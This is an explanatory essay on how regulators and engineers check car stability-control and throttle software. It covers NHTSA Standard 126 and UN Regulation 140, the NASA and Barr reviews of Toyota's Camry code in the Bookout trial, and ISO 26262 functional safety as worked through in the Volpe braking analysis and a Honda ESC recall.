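The agency asked carmakers for documents rather than delay the rule for several years of research or drop understeer from it, both of which it rejected on safety grounds. On request, a carmaker must supply a hardware diagram, a written explanation of how the system works and a supporting logic diagram. For understeer in particular, it must describe the inputs and calculations the computer uses and how the algorithm then controls the brakes and engine.

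Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, argued that a requirement without a test is unenforceable. NHTSA answered that it could check whether the car had the necessary hardware and whether the documents described a way of limiting understeer. It also thought carmakers were very unlikely to remove a function their systems already had. The document review is the closest Standard 126 comes to examining the program, and it relies on the maker's own description. A logic diagram can show that the program has a branch for understeer, but not whether the thresholds are sensible or the code matches the diagram. The agency also expected makers to request confidentiality for much of the material, so outsiders would probably not see it.

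### What the driver must be told

A car must have a warning lamp that stays lit for as long as ESC has a fault. To test the lamp, technicians disconnect the power to an ESC component, or the connection between two components, then drive the car at about 30 mph, making turns and a stop. The lamp must light within two minutes. It must light again after a restart and go out once they reconnect everything.

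A severed wire is easy to detect. The procedure in NHTSA's standard includes no fault like the corroded connector in the recall described earlier, which sent wrong but believable steering readings.

By contrast, a signal that ESC is acting is optional, and a maker that provides one may flash the fault lamp for the purpose.

If a carmaker provides an "ESC Off" control, a separate lamp must normally show that the driver has used it, and ESC must come back on the next time the car starts, with narrow exceptions for some four-wheel-drive settings. Safety groups opposed the control except for freeing a car from snow or mud. NHTSA allowed it partly because it feared that drivers would otherwise permanently disable the system themselves.

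### The United Nations version

UN Regulation 140 applies much the same test within type approval, so an authority sees the results before the car goes on sale. Its provisions began as part of Regulation 13-H, on brakes, and later became a separate regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. CarSim's *The Sine with Dwell Test*, a page from a maker of simulation software, describes the UN requirements as more or less a duplicate of the American ones. Australia's national standard adopts Regulation 140, and the Australian Government (2017) also accepts the equivalent UN global technical regulation, with some exemptions. Canada has its own version, and Transport Canada's *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) still uses the sine with dwell test.

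Under the UN rule, a maker may test one version of a car on a track and use a computer model to show that its variants would also pass. The rule allows this because a European model may come with many combinations of engine, body, suspension and wheels, and *Simulation-based Certification of ESC Systems for Passenger Vehicles in Europe* describes the burden of showing that all of them comply.

Before engineers apply a simulation to variants of a car, they must check it against measurements from the real car. ISO (2016), the international standards body, sets out a method for doing this with the sine with dwell test. Close agreement on the tested car is good evidence that the simulation will be accurate for a variant with slightly different springs, but weaker evidence for one with different tyres, because errors in modelling the tyres also make the simulated skid wrong. The simulation must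 include the ESC program or a model of it, but the authority still judges the car's calculated motion, not the code that produced it.

The regulation's test involves turning a steering wheel and checking a lamp in front of the driver, so it needs rewriting for automated vehicles, which may have neither a steering wheel nor a driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 140* lists a series of drafts from 2025, by the United Kingdom, the European Commission and industry groups, for applying the regulation to vehicles with an automated driving system.

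### What one manoeuvre on dry pavement shows

The test serves NHTSA's purpose well. A machine does the steering, so the result does not depend on a driver's skill, and every vehicle the agency evaluated behaved very differently with ESC on and off. Passing is also not automatic, since one new vehicle in the agency's research did not meet the oversteer criteria. That vehicle had the most advanced technology of the group, including computer-controlled steering.

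But the test road must be dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.9, and many skids happen on much more slippery roads. The same pass marks would not work on snow. With a coefficient of 0.3, the tyres can accelerate a car sideways at no more than 2.9 m/s², which moves it at most 1.7 m in 1.07 seconds, so even a perfectly controlled car would fall short of the required 1.83 m.

The sine with dwell test is run on a dry road, so it also barely tests the friction estimate, the hardest part of the program. A program that always treated the road as dry asphalt could in principle pass. The test doesn't include a heavily loaded car, worn tyres or a driver who brakes in the middle of the bend, and it doesn't check whether the system leaves the brakes alone when nothing is wrong.

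NHTSA noted that carmakers test stability control over weeks of development, in hundreds of conditions, including ice that changes by the minute. Those tests are closer to real driving, but another laboratory could not repeat them exactly. The agency therefore could not put them in a legal standard, and the carmakers keep the evidence.

Requiring specific equipment partly makes up for not examining the program. The agency saw no reason for a maker to pay for all the sensors and valves and then program them to work only during the test. This is a reasonable assumption, because a carmaker has little to gain from worse stability control once the hardware is in the car, whereas an engine maker can save fuel by turning down emission controls on the highway. But the argument depends on the maker's motives, so it offers less protection against a program that is poor by accident.

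The main check on how stability control (ESC) performs in real driving is the crash record, which includes snow, worn tyres and frightened drivers. But the record gives an average over many systems, so a mediocre one can go unnoticed. It has also become harder to use, because the studies all compared cars with ESC to similar cars without it, and the United States has required ESC on almost every new light vehicle since September 2011. If a maker rewrites its program today, there is no new version of the car without ESC to compare it with.

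## What happened when outsiders read the code?

NHTSA made stability control compulsory without reading any manufacturer's code. In 2010, however, it asked NASA to search the source code of Toyota's electronic throttle for anything that could make a car accelerate on its own. Two years later a second team, hired by lawyers suing Toyota, began reading the same code and came to a very different conclusion. The two reviews are the best-documented case of outsiders inspecting a car's control software.

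### A throttle without a cable

In an older car, a cable runs from the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which controls how much air enters the engine and therefore its power. Toyota replaced the cable in the Camry with an electronic system from the 2002 model year. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, an ECU calculates how far the valve should open, and an electric motor moves it.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes several safeguards. If one pedal sensor fails, the computer limits the throttle valve to about 18 degrees, which is enough to drive home slowly. If either sensor shows that the driver has released the pedal, the computer cuts the fuel whenever the engine exceeds 2,500 rpm. A second processor monitors the main one, and the throttle motor has power only while both processors enable it.

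Reports of unintended acceleration were rare, at about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles. Between 2000 and 2010, NHTSA received 426,911 complaints about all makes and all kinds of problems. Reviewers classified 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those involved Toyotas. Unintended acceleration became a national controversy after August 2009, when a California Highway Patrol officer and his family died in a runaway Lexus, a Toyota brand. The car had a floor mat from another model, which could trap the pedal. Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States in 2009 and 2010 for trapped or sticking pedals, according to a February 2011 press release from the U.S. Department of Transportation. Both defects were mechanical, but many people suspected the electronics, and members of Congress asked NHTSA to investigate.

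Complaint counts could not settle the matter. NASA found that complaints rose with publicity and did not consistently rise when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. Kane, Liberman and colleagues, of the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, disagreed in *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), a critique of the government's study. They reported that even before the first news reports, owners of Camrys with the electronic throttle had complained at a higher rate than owners of earlier Camrys.

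### NASA's search

The software team worked from mid-April to mid-August 2010, mostly on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, because that model year had a consistently high complaint rate. The car's program had more than 280,000 lines. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the software appendix to the main report, reports that Toyota kept the code in its offices in California and at a law firm, and that the engineers could not take it away. The code's comments were in Japanese. Toyota supplied computers, interpreters and a rotation of specialists from Japan, and answered more than 100 formal requests.

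The team began with static analysis, in which a tool checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. One tool listed 962 possible buffer overruns, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory, while another listed 39. The engineers reviewed the warnings and found none that would lead to unintended acceleration. They also used model checking, which explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified version of the program. Their models covered the parts that read the sensors and drive the throttle motor. The problems they found required unrealistic delays, and none opened the throttle.

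The program's shared memory was harder to check. It held 9,273 variables that any part of the program could change, and a reviewer would have to confirm for each one that no two parts interfered. NASA estimated that this would take 17 to 34 weeks, at five to ten minutes per variable, but the entire software study lasted about 17 weeks. The team therefore checked a small random sample, found no discrepancies, and otherwise relied on Toyota's statement that it had inspected them all.

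Other engineers tested hardware on benchtop simulators and on six Toyotas that NHTSA had bought from owners who had complained. They exposed the cars to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 for normal certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened.

NASA found two theoretical ways the electronics could open the throttle wide without storing a trouble code. In one, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors together produce the same signals as a pressed pedal. In the other, the software in the main processor malfunctions and the second processor does not detect it.

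There was some physical evidence for the first. A pedal from a complainant's car contained a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that can grow from tin plating, and the whisker had shorted the two sensor outputs together. In tests with this fault, the car responded jerkily and under some conditions could reach full throttle without the safeguard that lets the brake override the pedal. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle valve. A runaway would need a second fault that occurred at the right moment and had an electrical resistance in a precise range.

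NASA thought double faults in the pedal were unlikely because single faults should be far more common, and should usually store a code and lead to a warranty repair. For cars with under 36,000 miles, it counted 249 such repairs and 305 complaints that a double fault might explain. That was too few repairs to support the theory that double faults caused the complaints.

Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), commissioned by Safety Research & Strategies, criticized this comparison. Nobody knew what proportion of faults led to repairs or what proportion of incidents led to complaints. By NASA's rule, 57 fewer complaints would have counted as evidence for an electronic cause, which makes little sense. The objection is sound, but the comparison was only part of NASA's case. The team had also measured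 the circuits of the six complainants' cars and found no sign of the necessary short circuits.

With the tools it used, NASA found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. It added that no reasonable amount of testing could prove such a system free of errors, so the lack of proof against it "does not vindicate the system". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was less careful, announcing that "the verdict is in" and that Toyotas had no electronic cause of high-speed unintended acceleration.

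The National Research Council concluded in 2012 that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation. The council relied on NASA's work, NHTSA's own analysis of thousands of complaints, and data recorders from crashed cars. It also accepted NHTSA's reasoning that working brakes should hold a car that starts from rest or low speed, and that the agency had found no way for the throttle system to disable them. If a driver reports that the brakes failed in such a case, but they show no damage afterwards, the driver probably pressed the wrong pedal. The council made an exception for prolonged braking at high speed that leaves the brakes badly overheated. It reached these conclusions before the second review of the code became public.

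### Eighteen months with the same program

Michael Barr, a specialist in software for embedded computers, led that review for the plaintiffs. According to his *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013), his team of seven engineers started in January 2012. They had about 18 months with the code in a secure room in Maryland and could build on NASA's earlier work. In October 2013, Barr presented the results to an Oklahoma jury in Bookout v. Toyota, a case about a 2007 crash that injured a Camry's driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz.

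Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he showed the jury, contradicted NASA on several points of fact:

| Feature | NASA's account | Barr's account |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the stack (working memory) | 41%, a figure from Toyota | 94%, before counting recursion |
| Throttle variables | Protected by duplicate copies | No duplicate of the target throttle angle |
| Main processor's memory | Corrects single-bit errors | No error correction |
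| Software on the monitoring chip | Not analysed | Reviewed, with gaps found |

The stack is where a program keeps temporary data while one function calls another. The Camry's stack had 4,096 bytes. Toyota's tool had calculated a maximum use of 1,688, but Barr found that the analysis had missed about 350 functions and the operating system's own needs. He calculated a maximum use of 94 percent, which leaves about 250 bytes free. Neither figure includes recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through others, and uses more of the stack each time. NASA knew of this limitation and had left some of the recursion unanalysed. If the stack overflows, it overwrites the adjacent memory, where Barr's diagram placed the operating system's data. His figure shows that the margin was thin, but not that the stack ever overflowed in a car.

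The monitoring chip, the last defence against a failure of the main processor, was a more basic gap. Its software came from the supplier Denso. A Toyota witness testified that the company did not receive the source code for such chips or review their design. According to Barr, NASA did not receive it either, although NASA's report described "unrestricted access" to the system's source code. Philip Koopman, another of the plaintiffs' experts, also notes that NASA analysed only the main processor's software, and suggests that NASA accepted that the memory had error correction because Toyota had said so (Koopman, 2014).

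### How a task can die

The Camry's main processor ran 24 tasks, small programs that take turns running many times a second. One of them read the accelerator pedal, calculated the throttle angle, handled cruise control and contained most of the fail-safes. Its name was confidential, so the court called it Task X.

The operating system keeps a list in memory of which tasks to run, with one bit, a 1 or a 0, for each. An electrical disturbance can flip a bit, as can another part of the program that writes to the wrong address. Engineers call this memory corruption. If the bit for Task X changes from 1 to 0, the processor stops running Task X but continues with the rest. Barr called this task death. A separate task that drives the throttle motor keeps reading the last throttle command and holds the valve at that angle, whatever the driver does with the accelerator.

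Programmers can guard against corruption by mirroring, which means storing each important value along with a copy that has every bit flipped. For example, 20 is 00010100 in binary, and its flipped copy is 11101011. If a stray write changes the original to 50, or 00110010, the two are no longer exact opposites and the program uses a safe default. Toyota mirrored many values, but Barr found that it had not mirrored the task list or the target throttle angle.

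NASA had considered corrupted data and thought it unlikely to cause a long runaway. The computer recalculates most values at least every 16 milliseconds, so a wrong one should be overwritten almost at once. Task death removes this protection, because the task that would correct the throttle command is no longer running.

Engineers on the case tested the idea by deliberately killing tasks in Camrys. In one run, with cruise control set to 68 mph, the car accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. Fifteen of the 24 tasks died undetected in at least one test, but most of those controlled functions such as spark timing, and their deaths would not have opened the throttle. Because the engineers killed the tasks themselves, the tests cannot show how often tasks die in ordinary driving.

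The watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor unless the software regularly resets it, would not reliably reveal that Task X had stopped. NASA wrote that the lowest-priority task reset the timer, so a reset proved the processor had time for everything else, but Barr placed the reset in a routine that the clock triggers automatically. Under either arrangement, the resets could continue without Task X, since removing one task leaves more time for the others.

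Such a fault can also vanish when the driver restarts the car, because the operating system then rebuilds its task list. Most trouble codes depended on Task X, so they would not be stored if Task X had stopped running. The car kept no record of the software's state before an incident, and its crash recorder saved no data from before the event. An inspection afterwards would therefore find no fault, whether the software had failed or the driver had pressed the wrong pedal.

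### The verdict and its weak link

The jury found for the plaintiffs. It awarded each victim $1.5 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", as Barr reported. Toyota then settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could decide on punitive damages. About 500 other injury cases were pending at the time. Koopman also lists a separate $1.6 billion settlement for owners' economic losses.

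Barr argued by elimination and did not claim to have found the particular bug behind the crash. Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, inspections found no mechanical fault, and there was evidence that the driver had braked. Another expert calculated that the car would have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. Barr concluded that an undetected death of Task X was more likely than not, which is the standard of proof in a civil trial. NASA had set itself a stricter standard, which required engineering analysis confirmed by vehicle tests and supported by complaints, warranty data or physical evidence. The two teams could therefore have reached different conclusions even if they had agreed completely about the code.

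Barr's argument depends on a doubtful assumption, that Bookout already had her foot on the brake, however lightly, when Task X died and never lifted it completely. The monitoring chip compared the brake signal with the main processor's response. If the driver pressed or released the brake after the task died, the chip detected the mismatch, cut the throttle and stalled the engine. A driver whose foot was off the brake when the task died would therefore have ended the acceleration with the first press.

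It also needs an explanation for why the brakes did not stop the car. Brakes use engine vacuum to multiply the driver's effort, and pumping the pedal while the throttle is 35 degrees open or more can exhaust the vacuum. NHTSA found that a Camry without vacuum, travelling at up to 30 mph with the throttle open by up to 35 degrees, would still slow at a quarter of a g if the driver pressed with about 112 pounds of force. That finding does not cover wider throttle openings. Bookout would have had to pump the pedal enough to lose the vacuum but never fully release the pedal. Barr answered that many people who pump the brakes do not release them fully. That is plausible, but nothing in the car recorded where Bookout's foot was.

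Toyota attributed the crash to driver error. *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reports that the company asked the judge in a concurrent federal case to exclude Barr's report, arguing that it introduced a new theory of the defect. One of Toyota's engineers had testified that all automotive software has bugs and that what matters is whether a bug is important. Critics of the verdict similarly argue that finding defects in a program does not show that one of them caused a crash.

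Barr rightly replied that the design could have had the monitoring chip restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. The chip already had the necessary signals and enough spare memory, so the check would have added nothing to the cost of each car. NASA had also noted that letting the brake override the throttle is a broad defence against electronic, software and mechanical causes, so this recommendation holds whoever is right about Bookout's crash.

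### What the two reviews settled

There is strong evidence of poor design practice, some of it from NASA. Both teams found thousands of shared variables, recursion in a safety-critical program, and frequent breaches of Toyota's own coding rules. They disagreed about how much this mattered. NASA noted that one tool's low warning rate was typical of a well-managed development process. Koopman told the jury that he did not need to inspect all 10,000 shared variables to know there was a problem, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013).

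Some of the numbers are less alarming than they seem. NASA counted 7,134 violations of a sample of the MISRA rules, the motor industry's guidelines for programming in C, and Barr counted more than 80,000 violations of the full set. But about 99 percent of NASA's total came from three rules about macros, which are shorthand that the compiler expands. Breaking those rules makes code harder to read and check, but seldom makes it dangerous. The unmirrored throttle command and the nearly full stack are more serious, because each is a specific weakness in a defence Toyota intended to provide.

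NASA worked with an incorrect stack figure and without the monitoring chip's code. Neither problem establishes that Toyota set out to mislead the agency. The stack figure came from a standard tool with a known limitation, and Toyota did not have the chip's code, though it could have asked Denso for it. Whether software caused the Oklahoma crash, or any other, remains disputed. The jury decided who should pay for that one crash, and NASA's study never ruled software out.

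Other experts have struggled to judge between the two because most of the material is secret. Barr's report, about 800 pages long, is not public. Kane and colleagues complained that redactions in the government's reports prevented a real peer review. Ladkin (2013), a safety researcher who had been reading Barr's testimony, admitted in the post *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* that he still had no clear idea what the code inspection had identified. Outsiders cannot check the code even for simple facts, such as which routine resets the watchdog.

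Direct inspection also takes a lot of work. If Barr's seven engineers had all worked full time for 18 months, they would have spent about ten person-years on a program of about 280,000 lines. At that rate, ten million lines would take nearly 400 person-years, and a luxury car in 2012 already had several times that many lines. The estimate is crude because the team also examined other models and probably did not work full time. The National Research Council called electronic throttles simple and mature compared with the systems that were following them.

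NASA recommended only that NHTSA consider whether more study, regulation or policy was needed, including controls on safety-critical functions like those already used in railways, aerospace, the military and medicine. NASA had not examined how Toyota managed hazards during design. Barr faulted the company for having no formal safety process. ISO 26262, the standard for such processes, appeared only after Toyota had built the car.

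## How does functional safety turn a hidden decision into evidence?

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, sets out how carmakers should develop electronics so that a fault is unlikely to hurt anyone. Barr's team looked for weaknesses in a finished program, whereas ISO 26262 has the carmaker's own engineers start before the program exists. They list what could go wrong, grade each danger, write requirements to prevent it and keep evidence that the product meets them. A reviewer can check this work even though the decision to brake a particular wheel stays hidden.

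Carmakers seldom publish this work, but the US government has published a worked example. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) applies the first part of the standard to brakes with ABS, ESC and traction control, which brakes a spinning wheel or cuts engine power when a car accelerates. Becker, Arthur and Brewer worked at the Volpe Center, the US transport department's research centre, with NHTSA's support. Their braking system represents common designs, not any one product. They analysed dangers including a car that brakes when nobody has asked it to, and produced eight safety goals and 198 requirements.

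### Drawing the boundary

The analysts first decided what belonged to the system. The system covered everything from the brake pedal to the brake pads, including the control module, the valves and pump that change the pressure at each wheel, and sensors such as those for wheel speed and yaw rate. The analysts left out the tyres, the steering, and functions such as emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which send braking requests to the control module. They assumed that those requests were correct.

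That assumption affects what counts as a fault. The analysts defined unintended deceleration as slowing more, or faster, than the driver or another vehicle system has commanded. If the emergency-braking system misclassifies a shadow as a lorry and commands a full stop, brakes that carry out the command have no fault under this definition. The emergency-braking system needs a separate analysis. If that system has no fault either, the error falls under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

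### Finding what can go wrong

The analysts looked for hazards in two ways. One was a hazard and operability study, in which they listed 23 functions of the system and combined each with seven guide phrases, such as "more than intended" and "not requested". One function controls brake pressure so that the wheels don't lock. Combining it with "locked function" gives a malfunction in which the pressure stays in the brakes after the request has ended, so the car keeps slowing. The analysts identified 171 malfunctions this way, 159 of which could lead to a hazard.

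The second method, system-theoretic process analysis, starts from commands. The analysts took each command that the control module or the driver can give and considered when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it or get its strength wrong. For example, the command to raise the brake pressure at all four wheels is correct if cruise control has requested braking, unless the command is too strong or lasts too long. If neither the driver nor any other system has requested braking, the same command causes unintended deceleration. This method suits software well because a command can be dangerous even when no part has broken.

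The first method yielded nine hazards and the second thirteen, which the analysts merged into a list of nine. Only the first revealed the danger of a car rolling backwards when its hill-hold feature fails. The second drew attention to conflicts between commands, such as one system's command for more braking and another's for less. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that their list of malfunctions was not exhaustive and depended on the analyst's judgement, and a reviewer who sees only the finished list can't tell what the analysts missed.

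### Three ratings and a grade

Each hazard then gets an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how strict the development must be. It depends on three ratings:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often cars are in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. E4 covers situations that can take up more than 10 percent of driving time.
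- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The standard sets out the result in a table. A zero in any rating means that no level applies. For all the other combinations, the table gives the same answer as adding the three numbers:

$$S + E + C = 10 \to D, \quad 9 \to C, \quad 8 \to B, \quad 7 \to A$$

A total of six or less means that ordinary quality management is enough.

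The analysts described 201 driving situations by speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. They rated the hazards in these situations and kept the worst result for each hazard. They rated unintended deceleration at level D, which requires S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability. This means they judged that unwanted braking could kill in at least one common situation, and that the people involved could do little to prevent it. If any one of the three ratings had been a step lower, the hazard would have been level C.

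Brakes that fail to respond were also rated D. The analysts imagined a driver braking hard at 40 to 100 km/h in heavy traffic on a moderate bend, and rated this S3, E4 and C3. They gave only a B to a car that turns too much because ESC does not intervene. Their example was an evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking at more than 100 km/h. The crash could be just as deadly and the car just as hard to control, but such manoeuvres are uncommon, so they rated exposure E2, which brings the total to eight.

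Adding the ratings has some basis in probability. The standard's guidance puts E3 at 1 to 10 percent of driving time and E2 below 1 percent. For controllability, C2 means that at least 90 percent of drivers could avoid harm, and C1 means at least 99 percent. Each step in either rating therefore represents a roughly tenfold change in probability, and adding steps is a crude way of multiplying probabilities. Severity has no such scale, so it is a value judgement to treat the step from severe injury to probable death as equal to a tenfold change in exposure.

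### From one goal to many requirements

The safety goal is to prevent the hazard, which here means preventing unintended deceleration under all operating conditions. The goal inherits the hazard's level D. It also needs a threshold, because no brake delivers exactly the force the driver requests. The analysts left the value blank but mentioned that some manufacturers use 0.2 g. A car slowing at that rate loses about 7 km/h every second, and a carmaker using that threshold would not count gentler unwanted braking as a breach of the goal.

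Next, the analysts looked for causes. For example, the control module might command too much pressure at the rear wheels because of a damaged circuit board, a short circuit, corrupted software settings or a flaw in the logic that chooses between competing requests. Across all the hazards, the second method gave 722 possible causes of dangerous commands. Of these, 51 were software errors and 77 were wrong or incomplete models or calibrations, a category that would include a poor friction estimate. The counts don't show how likely each cause is.

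The requirements are meant to block these causes or limit their effects. One, that ESC must not cause unintended deceleration when it acts, does little more than repeat the goal, but others are more useful. The control module must check whether the readings that ESC uses are plausible, and if it can't, it must switch ESC off and light an amber lamp. An electronics failure must not interfere with the hydraulic path from the pedal to the brakes. ABS must not produce feedback that confuses the driver into braking unsafely, a requirement that covers the pedal vibration so many American drivers took for a fault.

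Engineers call a condition such as "ESC off, everything else working" a safe state. It is only relatively safe, because the driver has no help from ESC in a skid. Becker and colleagues thought this could still be better than letting a faulty ESC turn the car, especially as a driver who sees the warning lamp may drive more cautiously. The system typically has 150 to 250 milliseconds to detect the fault and reach the safe state. A car at 110 km/h travels 5 to 8 metres in that time.

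Many of the other time limits and thresholds are marked "to be determined" because the analysis was not based on a particular design. A carmaker has to set them, and its choices determine how the car behaves. Two companies could meet the same 198 requirements with systems that tolerate different amounts of unwanted braking, and an outsider would need each company's numbers to compare them.

The analysis also has a gap that matters to crash investigators. The analysts found five ways that data storage, one of the 23 functions, could fail, and judged that none led to a hazard. They did require the system to store a trouble code whenever it breaches a safety goal, but at the ordinary quality level. These judgments follow from the method, since a missing record cannot make a car crash. A braking system could therefore meet level D and still leave investigators with as little evidence as the Camry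 did.

### Testing a broken car

The steering test in Standard 126 shows how a car behaves when its stability control works. Functional safety also requires tests with something broken. Becker and colleagues sketched eleven driving scenarios for such tests, including two for unintended deceleration. Both take place at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic. In one, the driver brakes lightly. In the other, the driver isn't braking, but another system, such as adaptive cruise control, has sent a braking request.

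Engineers then introduce faults on purpose. They might expose the control module to electromagnetic interference, short-circuit the connection to the brake-pressure sensor, or send a false braking request over the car's data network. They can also imitate a software error by making the module send a braking command when it shouldn't. The car passes if it detects the fault, brakes by the right amount, limits what the electronics can do and warns the driver.

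Some of these faults are harder to detect than the severed wire in the federal warning-lamp test. In a scenario for unintended turning, engineers reverse the yaw-rate signal, so the sensor reports a clockwise turn while the driver steers anticlockwise. The reading is within the normal range, and the module can reject it only by comparing it with readings from other sensors. A test like this is much closer to the fault in which a corroded connector made ESC brake without cause.

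The analysts said their scenarios were a small fraction of what a real system might need. They also left out the driver's reaction, which they said would take a separate study. The C3 rating is therefore untested, because controllability depends on what people can do when the car brakes unexpectedly.

### Forty failures a year

For hardware, the standard sets numerical targets. The braking analysis requires engineers to demonstrate the fault metrics for each safety goal. The standard's targets rise with the level:

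| Target | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Dangerous failures per hour | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁸ |

A single-point fault breaches the safety goal by itself, with no safeguard to catch it. A latent fault does no harm at first and goes unnoticed, like a dead battery in a smoke alarm, but leaves the car exposed to a second fault.

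Suppose the safety-related parts of a brake controller together fail once every million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. A single-point metric of 99 percent means safeguards cover all but 1 percent of those failures. The uncovered failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, exactly the limit for level D. No more than a tenth of the other 99 percent may stay hidden.

Now put that controller in 10 million cars, each driven 400 hours a year. Together they run for 4 billion hours, and the controllers have about 4,000 failures. Safeguards deal with 3,960 of them. The other 40 breach the safety goal:

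$$10^{-8} \times 10^{7} \times 400 = 40$$

The strictest level still allows 40 unwanted braking events a year among 10 million cars. That is very few, and most would probably not cause a crash. But the limit applies to each goal separately. The braking system has three goals at level D, so a design that only just met the limit for each could have 120 dangerous failures a year.

Engineers calculate these rates by adding up published or measured failure rates for the individual parts and estimating what share of failures the safeguards will catch. In the standard, the targets are mainly a way to compare designs. The calculated rates cover only random hardware failures, not a wrong part, a badly soldered joint or a mistake in the program.

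### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a capacitor fails because they have records of millions of similar capacitors. A program, by contrast, does not wear out. Every copy leaves the factory with the same mistakes, and a mistake takes effect whenever the sensor readings and memory contents reach the state that triggers it. Nobody can say how often that happens for an undiscovered mistake, and once someone finds the mistake, the sensible response is to fix it.

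Under ISO 26262, software is therefore judged by how people wrote and checked it, and the rules get stricter as the level rises. At levels C and D, the standard strongly recommends avoiding recursion and any unjustified use of global variables, which any part of the program can change. The Camry's throttle program had recursion and thousands of global variables. At level D, colleagues should formally inspect the code, not just talk through it. A team may use other methods if it can give a good reason.

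Test coverage is a good example of what this evidence can do. Suppose that the program brakes a wheel if ESC is on and either the yaw-rate error or the sideslip error is above its threshold. The rule has three conditions, so there are eight combinations. For level D, the standard recommends tests which show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four are enough here:

| ESC on | Yaw error high | Sideslip error high | Brake? |
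|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the first and last tests would fail. But all four would pass with a badly chosen threshold, as long as the test inputs were clearly above or below it. Full coverage is good evidence that the program follows its logic, but very little evidence that the logic suits an icy road.

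An assessor then reviews the work. At level D, this person must be independent of the department that developed the system, including its management and budget, but may work for the same company. Unlike in aviation, no public authority has to supervise the review.

The standard also lets engineers divide a level D requirement between two independent parts of a system, each developed to a lower level. For instance, a main processor and a monitoring chip could each meet level B. This saves money, and two separate checks may well be better than one. But the two chips are not independent if they share a power supply or rely on the same wrong sensor reading. Toyota had never reviewed the software on the Camry's monitoring chip, so it could hardly have shown that the chip was independent.

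Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, compared ISO 26262 with five other standards and suggested a simpler way to grade software, by the severity of the possible outcome alone, as aircraft developers do. Carmakers would no longer need to estimate how often an unknown mistake will matter, which is the rating with the weakest basis. They would, however, have to develop the software that corrects skids as strictly as the software that prevents a loss of braking, since the Volpe analysts rated both dangers S3, and that would cost more.

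### A damaged capacitor and a loose bolt

In March 2013, Honda recalled 183,576 vehicles in the United States because their stability control could brake by itself. They were Honda Pilots and two Acura models, built in 2004 and 2005. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Application of Brakes* (2013) gives two causes. Manufacturing may have damaged a capacitor in the control module, which could cause occasional slight braking. If the driver braked during the malfunction, the car might stop abruptly. On some Pilots, a loose electrical ground connection could also make the system brake without lighting the brake lights.

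American Honda (2013) described the first fault as a small brake force lasting a fraction of a second. It had received several complaints and knew of no crashes or injuries. Dealers fitted a short wiring harness with a new capacitor to every vehicle and checked the ground bolt on about 51,000 Pilots.

NHTSA's investigators took a more serious view of the braking. *Electronic Stability Control*, a copy of their closing summary on CarComplaints.com, lists 106 incidents among the Pilots alone, many with significant unexpected braking. None of the 106 led to a crash or injury. One complainant blamed the system for a crash that killed two people, but after interviewing that person and reviewing the police report and witness statements, the investigators did not find enough evidence of a connection.

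The summary also explains the abrupt stops. If the driver pressed the pedal during a malfunction, even gently, the system could switch on brake assist, a feature that rapidly raises the braking force in an emergency. Releasing the pedal ended it. The first Volpe test for unintended deceleration, in which the driver brakes lightly and engineers introduce a fault, would check for this kind of behaviour. The Volpe study was done with hindsight, since it included a review of NHTSA's recalls and complaints.

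The incidents can be roughly compared with the hardware target. Honda recalled about 101,000 Pilots. If each ran for 400 hours a year for eight years, together they ran for about 320 million hours. At the level D limit, they would have had about three dangerous failures in that time. Investigators counted 106 incidents, about 33 times as many, and drivers probably didn't report every incident. But some of the 106 may have been too mild to breach a safety goal with a threshold of 0.2 g.

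The recall shows how far a real fleet can depart from a calculated failure rate when the cause is a damaged part or a loose bolt. ISO 26262 has separate rules for production, but its failure-rate calculation does not include those faults. The cars predate the standard, so the recall isn't evidence that the standard fails.

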